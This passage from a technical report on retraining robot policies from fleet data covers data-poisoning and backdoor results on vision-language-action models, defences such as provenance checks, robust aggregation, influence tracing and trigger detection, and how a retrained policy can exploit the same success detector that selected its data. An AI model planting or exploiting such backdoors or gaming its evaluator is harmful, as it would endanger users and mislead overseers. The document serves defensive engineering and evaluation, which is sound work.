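Bühler and Schutera poisoned their own policies, as did Kalra and colleagues, and neither team describes a confirmed attack on a working fleet. Their results show that poisoning is feasible, but not how often anyone tries it. Accidental faults are the more clearly established problem for a company deciding what to fix first.

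### Checking recordings and where they came from

Automatic checks can catch many accidents before training. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, put 10,207 hours of robot data into one format and looked for sudden jumps, extreme values, impossible arm positions and movements that didn't match the commands. They marked 135 hours, or 1.3 per cent, for exclusion. The Qwen team also draws the robot's recorded position over the camera image and rejects recordings in which the drawing and the real arm don't overlap enough, which would probably catch a camera that has been knocked out of place. Some faults, such as a constant offset in the recorded hand position, can be corrected without discarding the recording.

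People can catch faults that software misses. Inspectors for *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025) look for frozen camera views, shaking arms and objects pushed by accident, and record the time of each fault. If the robot repeatedly bumps objects just before grasping them, its gripper is probably badly aligned, so engineers can fix the alignment as well as remove the faulty episodes.

None of these checks shows that no one has tampered with an episode. The altered racing images would pass a test of movements and commands, because the actions paired with them were correct.

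Provenance, the record of where each episode came from, helps engineers act once they suspect a source. For the drawer robot, this record should include the robot, site, operator, policy version, software version and date of last calibration. *HoloBrain-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes storing a description of the hardware and its firmware version with each package of data. It also describes replaying recordings on several physical robots, which can expose movements that work on only one. Missing records can lead engineers to exclude data. *SCAP* (2026) reports excluding about 2,420 hours because the position of the robot's hand was missing and another 2,000 because the data could not be validated.

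A digital signature can show that a particular robot sent an episode and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the robot was working properly or that nobody had broken into it. Deleting a bad source's episodes doesn't remove their effect from a policy that has already learned from them, so engineers have to retrain without those episodes or go back to an older version.

Engineers can quarantine data from new sources, checking it and training a trial policy on it before adding it to the pool. This should stop a badly installed robot from affecting the others. It is weaker against an attacker who behaves well until the quarantine ends. Limiting each source's share of the data doesn't solve the problem either. In a pool the size of Bühler and Schutera's, a limit of 1 per cent would still let one source contribute three poisoned episodes.

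### Training with and without a source

Engineers can directly test whether a source does harm by training one policy with its data and one without, then testing both. For 50 sources, this takes 50 extra training runs and many more robot trials. If a single source causes a visible fault, engineers can instead retrain without half of the sources, see whether the fault disappears, and keep dividing the suspect half, which takes about six rounds. But small differences between policies may be due to chance, and the tests won't reveal a backdoor unless they include its trigger.

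However, the suspect data may contain the trigger. Engineers could run the suspect recordings through the policy trained without them and look for episodes where its predicted actions differ sharply from the recorded ones. This might reveal altered actions like those in the brick experiment. It would be much less likely to reveal the racing-car attack, and it would also flag legitimate recordings of unusual drawers.

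### Robust aggregation

In federated learning, each robot trains on its own data and sends a central server a model update instead of its episodes. The server normally averages the updates. If five robots send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 for one parameter, the average is 10.8, but the median is 1.0. Robust aggregation uses the median or a more elaborate rule to limit the effect of bad updates.

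These rules depend on assumptions about who is honest. *ProDiGy* (2025) assumes that fewer than half of the contributors are corrupt. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) requires only one honest contributor, but also requires an honest server with its own trustworthy dataset. The paper tests the method on standard image-recognition tasks, not on robots.

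*Beyond Easy Clients* (2026) tests the effect of a faulty contributor in simulated robot navigation. The researchers replaced one robot's actions with random ones during training, and the server had no information about which robot was faulty. Their own weighting method had the highest success rate, 75.6 per cent. Giving more weight to robots that earned higher rewards also worked better than a plain average. But a robot with a difficult job may also earn low rewards, so a fleet that weights robots by reward could lose what it learns from hard cases.

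That conflict affects robust aggregation generally, because an honest robot in an unusual kitchen can look like a faulty one. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing such methods, includes a step that reduces the differences among honest updates before they are combined. Robust aggregation rules also need a separate update from each contributor. Most of the loops described earlier pool episodes instead, so their engineers would first have to calculate an update for each source.

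### Tracing failures to episodes with CUPID

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, start from the policy's test results and work back to the demonstrations that contributed to them. Their method uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example had slightly more weight, without retraining the model. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

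Here $\tau$ is a test attempt of $H$ steps, and $R$ is 1 if it succeeded and −1 if it failed. The term $\psi$ estimates how much giving extra weight to a training step with state $s$ and action $a$ would raise the log-probability of the test action $a'$ in state $s'$. A demonstration gets a low score if it made the actions in failed attempts more likely, and engineers can remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations.

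In one experiment, a real robot arm had to take a book from a shelf, sometimes with another book lying on top. The demonstrations included two ways of pulling the book out, and each happened to occur more often with one background colour. The policy learned to use the background as a cue and succeeded 44 per cent of the time. After CUPID selected the data, success rose to 84 per cent. The background had acted like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had planted it. The misleading demonstrations were accurate recordings of successful attempts, so a check for broken sensors would not have caught them.

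In another experiment, the arm had to put a recycling bin under a shelf. The arm slid the bin in two thirds of the demonstrations and lifted it in the rest. When the researchers changed the bin's balance so that sliding no longer worked reliably, the original policy failed every time. CUPID linked those failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the selected data succeeded 84 to 88 per cent of the time. CUPID needed only 25 test attempts for each real task to calculate the scores.

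The calculation takes about as much computation as training the policy, which could be a problem for a large fleet. Engineers also have to decide how many demonstrations to remove, and on one simulated task removing almost any of them made the policy worse. The method depends on correctly judging whether each test attempt succeeded, so a biased success detector could lead it to remove good data.

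Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on uneven and misleading demonstrations, not on deliberately poisoned ones. Its scores come from the attempts that engineers supply, so it is unlikely to find a backdoor if the trigger never appears in those attempts. It may be more useful after an incident. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the same approach as a way to diagnose failures during deployment. If a robot froze in a customer's kitchen, engineers could in principle use recordings of the failure to look for the training episodes that contributed to it.

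A robot can also check for triggers while it works. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small part of the camera image that has an unusual effect on the policy, then checks whether masking it returns the policy's internal measure of uncertainty to normal. The method needs no retraining, and the paper reports that it makes attacks less successful without harming ordinary performance. It looks for visual triggers, so it would probably miss one in the written instruction, such as the word that stopped Bühler and Schutera's arm.

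## How many trials does it take to notice that a retrained robot is worse?

A team needs about 82 trials of each version to reliably detect a fall in success rate from 80 to 60 per cent, and nearly 700 of each to detect a fall from 90 to 85 per cent. Researchers typically compare robot policies on only 20 to 30 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025). A test that small will reveal that a policy has lost a skill altogether, but it will miss most smaller losses. Bad labels, narrow data and faulty recordings can cause such losses, but so can retraining on good data.

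### How good data can make an old task worse

A policy stores all its skills in the same parameters, so training it on a new task also changes parameters that the old tasks depend on. Researchers call severe loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on real robot arms with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. They trained the policy on five single-arm tasks, one after another, using 500 demonstrations of each. In one run, the policy saw only the newest task's data at each stage. In another, the team used replay, which means mixing some old demonstrations into the new training data. The scores below give partial credit, and 100 means the robot completed every step.

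| Task, in training order | Policy trained on this task alone | One after another, new data only | One after another, with replay | All five tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
| Hang a cup | 97.5 | 0.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Press a button | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 33.3 |
| Fold a towel | 52.0 | 32.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Push a box | 85.0 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
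| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 | 82.6 |

The published averages imply that, without replay, the policy scored about 99 on the first four tasks just after learning each one, and 18 by the end. On five two-armed tasks, the final average was 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it.

Replay needed very little old data. The published algorithm keeps about 100 old episodes in all and draws one training batch in five from them. Keeping about 10 episodes worked almost as well. But when only one batch in twenty came from old data, performance on the earlier tasks fell by 21 points on average.

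Many loops, including RoboCat's, retrain on the whole pool, which is closer to the last column of the table. Even in that column, the button task fell to 33.3. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicts between tasks learned at the same time. They used only one random seed, so an unlucky run could also explain part of it.

The simulation study *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) agrees with these results more than its title suggests. Without replay, its two large pretrained policies lost 56 to 76 percentage points on earlier tasks. With about 20 per cent of the old data in replay, they lost almost nothing on one set of tasks, and on a harder set one policy gained 7 points and the other lost 8. With 2 per cent, they lost 10 to 20 points, while small policies trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. A few steps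 of fine-tuning also restored skills that seemed lost, so a team that notices the loss may be able to repair it with little extra training.

A policy can also lose abilities that no robot task measures. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that training the vision-language model Qwen3-VL only on robot data cut its score on POPE, a test of identifying the objects in a picture, from 88.87 to 0.04 per cent. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so a score near zero probably means that the model had stopped giving usable answers, and it may still have recognised some of the objects. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary picture questions did not prevent the loss.

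Changing the proportions of the training data can do similar harm, and a retraining loop changes them whenever it adds the robot's successes, which are mostly easy ones. *Actions as Language* (2025) notes that finding a good ratio of robot data to web data takes many training runs and real-world tests. When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-armed and two-armed tasks, their usual amount of replay no longer protected the two-armed skills. They had to replay more often and choose two-armed episodes twice as often as one-armed ones.

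An even more ordinary cause is a change in the scale of the actions. A policy usually outputs numbers on a standard scale, and software converts them into movements using the range of actions in the training data. If engineers recalculate that range for the new data, the same output can produce a different movement. In the real-robot study, keeping the first task's scale throughout worked better than changing it from task to task.

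Finally, two training runs on identical data produce different policies, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. In the simulation study, success rates averaged over a set of tasks had a spread between random seeds of about 0.4 to 2.8 points for the pretrained policies and 2 to 27 points for the small ones. A candidate can therefore be a few points worse by chance alone. A team can test the candidate to see whether it is worse, but has to train more than once to learn whether the new data is the cause.

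### What 25 trials can detect

Let $p_0$ be the old version's true success rate, $p_1$ the new version's, and $\bar{p}$ their average. The number of trials needed for each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate, the chance that the test reports a difference in either direction when the two versions are equally good, at 5 per cent. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference, at 80 per cent. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed.

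The last column converts trials into working time at about 2.4 minutes a trial. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) is the source for this rate, reporting that testing one well-known policy against its rivals took more than 2,500 trials and 100 hours of labour.

| Fall in success | Trials of each version | Staff hours for both |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 40% | 23 | 2 |
| 80% to 60% | 82 | 7 |
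| 90% to 80% | 199 | 16 |
| 80% to 70% | 294 | 24 |
| 90% to 85% | 686 | 55 |

With 25 trials of each version, a team can count on noticing a fall in the success rate only if it is as large as 80 to 40 per cent. If the rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the old version will most likely succeed about 20 times and the new one about 15. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 12 per cent of the time, so the result is not statistically significant. A test of this size detects a fall from 80 to 60 per cent only about a third of the time.

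A finding of "no significant difference" after 25 trials is therefore very weak evidence that a policy is as good as before. But forgetting as severe as Zhu and colleagues measured is easy to detect. Ten trials of each version will usually reveal a fall in success from 90 to 20 per cent, provided that somebody tests that task.

A team could save trials by treating the old version's success rate as known. If that rate were exactly 80 per cent, 36 trials of the new version would be enough to detect a fall to 60 per cent. But the robot or the room may have changed since the old tests, so it is safer to alternate the two versions on the same day, starting each pair of trials from the same position. Matching the starts also removes some of the noise, because an easy or hard start then affects both versions.

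### Harms that never happen in the test

Suppose a retrained drawer robot occasionally pulls so hard that it breaks the handle. If this happens with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing no breakage in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a clean test:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

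After 25 trials without a broken handle, the team can rule out only breakage rates above about 11 per cent. After 300, it can rule out only rates above 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, a fleet that makes 5,000 attempts a day would break 50 handles daily.

Ruling out failure rates above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble the robot's actual work. If every test drawer has a sturdy handle, even 30,000 trials will provide little evidence about fragile ones.

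### Testing many tasks, or stopping at a good moment

If a robot's performance hasn't changed on any of ten tasks, a team that tests each task at the 5 per cent level still has a $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40 per cent, chance of finding at least one statistically significant change. With 20 tasks, the chance is 64 per cent. The usual correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tasks. With ten tasks, detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent on any one task then takes about 139 trials of each version instead of 82, or nearly 2,800 trials across all ten tasks.

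Averaging the tasks avoids the false alarms but can hide a severe failure on one task. If a robot has an 80 per cent success rate on each of ten tasks and its rate on one falls to zero, the average falls only to 72 per cent. A team therefore needs results for each task, even if it also reports an average.

Stopping when the results look good causes a similar problem. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, explain that a test of fixed size is valid only if the data are tested once. If the result is inconclusive and the team adds more trials and tests again, a difference is more likely to appear by chance. By a standard calculation, testing at five equally spaced points, each time at the 5 per cent level, raises the rate of false alarms to about 14 per cent, and testing at ten raises it to about 19 per cent. The bias is worse if the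 team adds trials only after disappointing results, because if it keeps retesting a disappointing candidate, it will eventually get a flattering result.

Sequential tests let a team check the results repeatedly by requiring stronger evidence at each check. In STEP, a method by Snyder and colleagues, the team chooses an error rate and a maximum number of trials beforehand. The software then works out, for every possible combination of the two policies' success counts, whether to declare one policy better or continue testing. It spreads the permitted error over all the checks so that the total stays within the chosen rate. If the evidence is still too weak after the maximum number of trials, the test ends without a decision.

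STEP needed up to 32 per cent fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods, and in one comparison over several tasks it saved more than 160 simulated trials. The 32 per cent figure compares STEP with other sequential tests, so it doesn't apply directly to the table above. The saving over a fixed test depends on how much the policies differ. A robot that has forgotten a task will fail quickly enough to end the test early, while comparing two similar versions may take every planned trial. STEP also assumes that trials are independent and conditions stay the same.

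### Robots that test themselves

AutoEval automates most of the human work in a real-world test. For each task, Zhou and colleagues trained a success detector on about 1,000 images and a second policy, which resets the scene after each attempt, on about 100 demonstrations. Software restarts failed motors and calls a person when it can't recover. One station can run about 500 trials a day, so the 1,372 trials needed to detect a fall in success rate from 90 to 85 per cent would take just under three days. In one 24-hour run, people had to intervene three times.

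The researchers compared AutoEval with human-run tests of six policies, using 50 trials per policy and task. The success rates from the two methods had an average correlation of 0.942, where 1 is perfect agreement. To measure ranking errors, the researchers found the largest true gap in success rate between each policy and any other that AutoEval put in the wrong order relative to it. These gaps averaged 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. The policies' errors in predicting recorded actions were misleading about their success on the robot.

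These policies came from different projects and varied widely in design, so ranking them well does not show that AutoEval could tell apart two successive versions of one policy. When the researchers examined 50 trials, they found three false successes that followed failed resets, enough to raise a score by six percentage points. If both versions get false successes equally often, the error mostly cancels out, but a policy that leaves objects in awkward places may cause more failed resets. Navasardyan and colleagues also point out that the AutoEval team compared the whole system with human evaluations but did not measure the detector's errors separately.

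A poor detector makes regressions harder to see even if it isn't biased towards either version. If it accepts a share $s$ of successes and $f$ of failures, a true fall of $\Delta$ in the success rate appears as a fall of $(s-f)\Delta$. The hypothetical detector used earlier, which accepts 90 per cent of successes and 36 per cent of failures, would make a fall from 80 to 60 per cent look like one from about 79 to 68 per cent. Detecting that smaller fall takes about 260 trials of each version instead of 82. AutoEval's detectors are probably better than this because the team trained each one for a single task and camera.

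After about eight hours of testing, the motors of AutoEval's cheap arm overheated and the same policy's scores began to drop. A team that tested the old version in the morning and the new one at night could mistake the drop for a regression. Zhou and colleagues now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. AutoEval also records only success or failure, works only on tabletop tasks, and can't vary the lighting or camera angle in a controlled way.

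### Blind comparisons in several laboratories

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) had human evaluators at seven universities compare policies on the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator chooses a task and a scene, then runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which is which. The evaluator scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which did better and explains why. Software combines these preferences into a ranking, accounting for differences in task difficulty and for some policies being better at certain tasks.

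RoboArena collected 612 comparisons, each between two of seven policies. For a reference ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 trials in all. RoboArena's ranking agreed with this reference better than the ranking from a conventional test with 44 trials per policy on 17 fixed tasks. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

The comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because the reference ranking used the same tasks and scenes as RoboArena did, while the conventional test used different ones. It is still good evidence that a narrow set of tasks can misrank policies meant for general use. But two versions of one policy are likely to be closer in performance than seven separate policies. To confirm that evaluators prefer the old version, a team needs about 194 comparisons if they choose it 60 per cent of the time, and about 780 if they choose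 it 55 per cent of the time.

RoboArena can't easily show what caused a regression, because evaluators choose different scenes. Atreya and colleagues say it is poorly suited to changing one condition at a time, such as camera position. They have not tested whether dishonest evaluators could manipulate the ranking. They also warn that developers may tune their policies to the evaluation, which would make it a worse guide to ordinary use.

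Even a company with a single laboratory can use the method's blind testing. An operator who doesn't know which version is new can't favor it with a slightly easier starting position or a generous score.

### Simulators and a correction for their errors

A simulator can run thousands of trials from exactly repeatable starting conditions, but its errors may affect some policies more than others. Zhou and colleagues used SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates real test scenes, to test the same policies as AutoEval. Its results matched the real ones well on some tasks. But when the task was to put a toy aubergine in a sink, a policy that usually succeeded on the real robot did very badly in simulation, so a team that relied on this test would have rejected a good policy. SIMPLER also couldn't simulate cloth, so the researchers left out the folding task.

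Badithela and colleagues propose a way to use an imperfect simulator without trusting it completely. Their method, SureSim, runs the policy in many simulated scenes and repeats a random selection of them on the real robot. Let $f_i$ be the simulated result in scene $i$ and $y_i$ the real one. With $n$ scenes tried both ways and $N$ tried only in simulation, the estimated success rate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

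Suppose the drawer robot succeeds in 85 per cent of 1,000 simulated pulls. Engineers also try 50 of those pulls on real drawers, and in these the robot succeeds 84 per cent of the time in simulation and 70 per cent in reality. The simulator overstates success by 14 points in this sample, so subtracting 14 from 85 gives an estimated real success rate of 71 per cent.

The correction removes the simulator's average error, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the simulator often predicts which individual attempts will fail. If simulated and real results vary equally and simulation is almost free, their correlation must be above 0.5 for this formula to beat real trials alone. In the team's own experiments, SureSim needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer hardware trials for the same precision, which would reduce 82 trials to about 62 to 66. It did not reduce the number of trials when the gap between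 simulation and reality was too large.

World models are learned simulators that generate video of what would happen if the robot carried out the policy's actions. They can start from a photograph of a new kitchen, so engineers don't have to build the scene by hand. Badithela and colleagues report that rankings from simulators and world models often correlate well with rankings from real trials, but that world models still hallucinate and don't reliably reproduce real physics. For example, a model that has learned mostly from successful pulls might show the drawer opening after the gripper has missed the handle.

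A second model then has to judge the generated video, and may be less accurate there than on real recordings. Wan and colleagues describe GE-Sim 2.0, whose developers found an eight-point gap in one judge's accuracy between the two kinds of video and attribute it to flaws in the generated images. The survey also lists WorldEval and WorldGym, whose developers never measured their judges' errors on generated video. Navasardyan and colleagues report that WorldGym's judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on real recordings, but that figure may not hold for the generated videos it scores.

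### When one detector selects the data and scores the result

Testing a retrained robot with the same success detector that chose its training episodes makes the evaluation circular. If the detector mistook some failures for successes, training on those episodes may have made the failures more common, and the detector still counts them as successes during testing.

The filtering formula shows how misleading this can be. With outcome shares $p_i$ and fixed acceptance rates $a_i$ as before, the policy's score is simply the share of attempts accepted, $\bar{a}$. If the next policy copies the accepted episodes exactly, its score is

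$$\bar{a}' = \sum_i \frac{p_i a_i}{\bar{a}}\,a_i = \bar{a} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\bar{a}}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ is the variance of the acceptance rates over the old policy's attempts. A variance can't be negative, so in this idealised loop the score never falls, whatever happens to the robot's real success rate. In the earlier example based on *CriticHack*, the score was still rising in the third round, when true success had begun to fall. More trials wouldn't help, because they would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

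Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the first and last versions with the training detector and also with a panel of detectors that played no part in training. The useful figure is the ratio of the two gains:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training detector}}}$$

The ratio is 1 if the panel's score rises as much as the training detector's, and negative if the panel's score falls while the detector's rises. Over the three rounds of the worked example, the training detector's score rises by 50 points and true success by 23, so a perfect panel would give a ratio of 0.46. A real panel could miss the problem if its members make the same mistakes as the training detector, as general-purpose models often do, so a person or a direct sensor needs to judge some of the trials.

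If a policy is trained and tested in the same simulator, any trick that works only in simulation will count as progress. SureSim corrects simulator results using paired real trials, but the correction can go out of date after retraining because the new policy may exploit different errors in the simulator. Engineers would need to repeat the paired trials for each candidate policy.

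## What should happen before a retrained policy reaches the whole fleet?

A company should compare a retrained policy with the old one, release it to a few robots first, and keep the old version so it can switch back. Tests before release will miss some rare faults, and an update sent to the whole fleet puts its faults into every robot at once. In October 2021, Tesla sent a faulty software update to more than 11,000 cars late on a Saturday. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and unnecessary emergency braking.

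### One fault in every robot

When several machines fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Suppose a fleet has 500 drawer robots, and each has a 1 per cent chance of having a worn gripper on any given day. If the grippers wear independently, about five robots will have the fault, and the number will almost never exceed 15. Now suppose that each policy update has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious fault. On average, 99 updates in 100 will cause no trouble, and the other will affect all 500 robots. The average is five faulty robots in both cases, but the spread is very different. For $N$ robots and a fault probability $q$, the standard deviations are

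$$\sqrt{Nq(1-q)} \;\text{ for separate faults}, \qquad N\sqrt{q(1-q)} \;\text{ for a shared one}$$

which here means about 2 robots and 50. A company can cover for five broken robots with spares, but spares that run the same policy are no help against a bad update.

In a retraining loop, a fleet-wide fault also affects the next round's data. If every robot starts to pull too hard, the new batch will contain only hard pulls. Keeping most of the fleet on the old version lets engineers continue to collect normal episodes and compare them with episodes from the new version.

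### Testing before the new policy takes control

Engineers first freeze the old version. They need to save its action scale and supporting software along with its weights. This gives them a fixed version to compare the candidate with and return to, but it doesn't detect faults or preserve the robots' hardware. If the company has replaced the grippers since the old policy was last tested, that policy may no longer work as well as it did in the test.

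The next step is to test both versions on old tasks and at sites that supplied no training data. This can reveal whether the retrained policy has lost skills or works only in familiar kitchens. The tests will miss small drops in performance unless the team runs hundreds of trials, and any problem the test conditions don't trigger.

Engineers can then run the candidate in shadow mode. The old policy controls the robot while the candidate receives the same images and instructions, and software records what the candidate would have done. The candidate can't break anything, so engineers can run this test at customers' sites. Shadow mode can catch software crashes, commands that arrive too late, and gross errors such as movements that are all 20 per cent too long.

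Shadow mode can't show where the candidate's actions would have led, because the old policy still controls the robot. If the candidate would have missed a drawer handle by a centimetre, the old policy grasps it anyway, and the next image shows the drawer starting to open. The candidate therefore never has to deal with its own mistakes, which is where a policy trained by copying is weakest. Disagreements between the two versions are also hard to interpret, since a candidate that would reach from the other side may be better or worse. Shadow mode is useful for rejecting a broken candidate but not for deciding which of two working versions is better.

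### Releasing to a few robots first

In a staged release, the company gives the new policy to a small part of the fleet and adds more robots if nothing goes wrong. The table shows the chance that a fault has appeared at least once by the end of each stage, assuming each of the 500 robots makes ten attempts a day.

| Stage | Attempts so far | Fault in 1 of 100 attempts | Fault in 1 of 1,000 | Fault in 1 of 10,000 |
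|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 robots for three days | 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| Then 50 robots for three days | 1,800 | over 99% | 83% | 16% |
| Then 200 robots for three days | 7,800 | over 99% | over 99% | 54% |

If the new policy breaks a handle once in 100 attempts, the fault will probably show up in the first stage, which would break about three handles, far fewer than a full release would break in a day. The rarest fault has only about an even chance of appearing before full release, after which it would occur about once every two days.

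These figures assume that somebody notices the fault and that the first sites are typical. If the company starts with ten robots in its own kitchens, and none of those kitchens has a soft-close drawer, the trial won't reveal a fault that only soft-close drawers cause. The first group should therefore include some difficult sites.

During each stage, engineers should compare robots running the new version with robots still running the old one over the same days. Otherwise, they might blame the update for problems caused by a busy week. They should also count events that don't depend on the success detector, such as emergency stops, human takeovers and complaints, and sort them by site. Monitoring will still miss harm that no sensor registers and no customer reports.

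Robots that still have the old version stored can return to it quickly if something goes wrong. It helps to decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback, because people who have worked on an update for weeks may be reluctant to withdraw it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that changes are easier to reverse when they are in small add-on modules instead of the main weights. Rolling back doesn't repair physical damage, such as a broken handle, and it brings back any fault that the update had fixed. It also leaves the withdrawn version's episodes in the data pool, so engineers have to find them by their version label and decide whether to exclude them.

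Continuous updating, as in SOP, leaves little time for any of these steps. A company could still let a few supervised robots learn continuously, then treat a daily copy of their policy as a candidate for release to the rest of the fleet.

Makers of driverless cars face a similar decision with each software release. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published guidelines in 2025 for approving a release by assessing the risk that remains in it.

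### Limits on speed and force

A separate controller can cap a robot's speed, force and working area, whatever the policy asks for. If the drawer robot can't pull harder than a set force, retraining can't teach it to tear off a sturdy handle. Speed limits also make collisions less harmful, because a moving arm's energy depends on the square of its speed:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

An arm with an effective moving mass of 10 kilograms carries 5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second but only about 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. Speed limits work even when nobody foresaw the fault, but they don't stop a robot from gently doing the wrong thing, such as opening the wrong drawer or putting cleaning fluid next to food.

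Safety limits should be separate from the parts that retraining changes. Nguyen and colleagues describe CBF-RL, a method that builds a safety constraint into training. A Unitree G1 humanoid trained this way learned to climb stairs and avoid obstacles without a separate safety filter at runtime. But later training could weaken a constraint that exists only in the policy's weights, just as it can erase an old skill.

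Some robots are also harder to stop safely than others. A fixed arm can usually stop where it is, but a humanoid that cuts power to its legs will fall over. The survey describes SafeFall, which predicts when a fall has become unavoidable and switches to a policy that protects the robot's vulnerable parts. Its developers tested it on a full-size humanoid by pulling the robot over with ropes at 3 metres per second. SafeFall limits damage to the robot, but does not necessarily protect a person standing next to it.

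### Tesla's withdrawn update of October 2021

In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Tesla traces the fault to a software error that disrupted communication between two chips when a car woke from one of two standby modes. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently and could report wrong speeds for other vehicles, which led to false warnings and braking. Since retraining did not cause the fault by Tesla's account, the case is evidence about releasing updates, not about learning from a fleet's own data.

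Tesla released the update late on 23 October to drivers in an early-access programme for its driver-assistance software. Reports of false braking arrived the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. By that evening, its engineers had found the cause and written a correction, which they tested overnight and began sending out the next morning. The recall covered 11,728 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. On 29 October, it told NHTSA that all but 17 of the cars it had counted by then had the corrected software.

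The fault occurred only after a particular sequence of events, so a test drive that began with the car fully awake would probably have missed it. But Tesla's engineers could reproduce it reliably within a day, which suggests that a test with the right sequence would have caught it before release. This is a reason to test a robot's start-up, waking and recovery from errors as well as the task itself.

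Limiting the release to early-access drivers kept the fault out of the rest of Tesla's fleet. A smaller first group might have helped further. Tesla had received 39 related reports by 27 October, or about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, a first group of 100 cars would have had a 28 per cent chance of producing at least one report, and a group of 1,000 would have had a 96 per cent chance. These figures are rough because Tesla switched off the faulty features within hours and some drivers may not have reported what happened.

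While emergency braking was off, however, those cars lacked its protection in a real emergency. A robot company could face the same tradeoff if it has to disable the feature that detects people.

The case has an unusually detailed public record because US rules require one. InsideEVs reports that the regulator told manufacturers they must file a recall notice when they send out a software update to fix a serious safety defect. That rule covers motor vehicles, so it would not require a notice for a similar fix to a kitchen robot.

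### Which updates should a robot be allowed to accept?

Nguyen and colleagues propose that a robot should accept only updates that keep it within an admissible region, a set of permitted states and changes. They describe five layers of protection. A trust region limits how much one update can change. A verification gate tests the update in a simulator or world model before it reaches the hardware. A monotonicity rule rejects any update that makes a protected safety skill worse. An alignment check compares the robot's objectives with what its operators and users want. The fifth layer lets people pause updates, restore an earlier version and lock critical parts, such as a walking controller that has passed its tests. The faster checks come first, so the system can reject a drastic change without running a simulation.

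The size of the permitted change can depend on uncertainty. In the survey's example, someone replaces a humanoid's gripper, so predictions about grasping become unreliable. The robot should accept only small corrections at first, then larger ones as it gains experience with the new gripper.

The verification gate depends on a model of the robot that becomes less accurate as the robot wears. The monotonicity rule has a more basic problem, because test results vary by chance. Suppose the old version and the candidate both succeed 90 per cent of the time on each of ten protected skills, and engineers test each version 20 times per skill. If the candidate must score at least as well as the old version on every skill, it will pass less than 1 per cent of the time. A workable rule would allow a small stated loss and require enough trials to show that the true loss is no larger.

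The survey also proposes a safety-regression rate, which measures how often the robot has been outside the permitted region:

$$\sigma(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau \le T} \mathbf{1}\left[s_\tau \notin C(s_\tau)\right]$$

Here $s_\tau$ is the robot's state at update step $\tau$, including its policy and the model of its own body, and $C(s_\tau)$ is the admissible region. If 2 of 50 updates break the safety requirements, the rate is 0.04. A low rate is reassuring only if the tests are good, because a company that never detects a violation will report zero. The rate also gives equal weight to a slight loss of balance control and a dangerous loss of collision avoidance.

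A second measure, the forgetting rate, compares each skill's present score with its best past score. Chance also affects this measure. If ten successive versions all have a true success rate of 90 per cent and each is tested in 20 trials, the best score will average nearly 99 per cent. The robot will then appear to have lost almost nine points on average, even though its skill has not changed.

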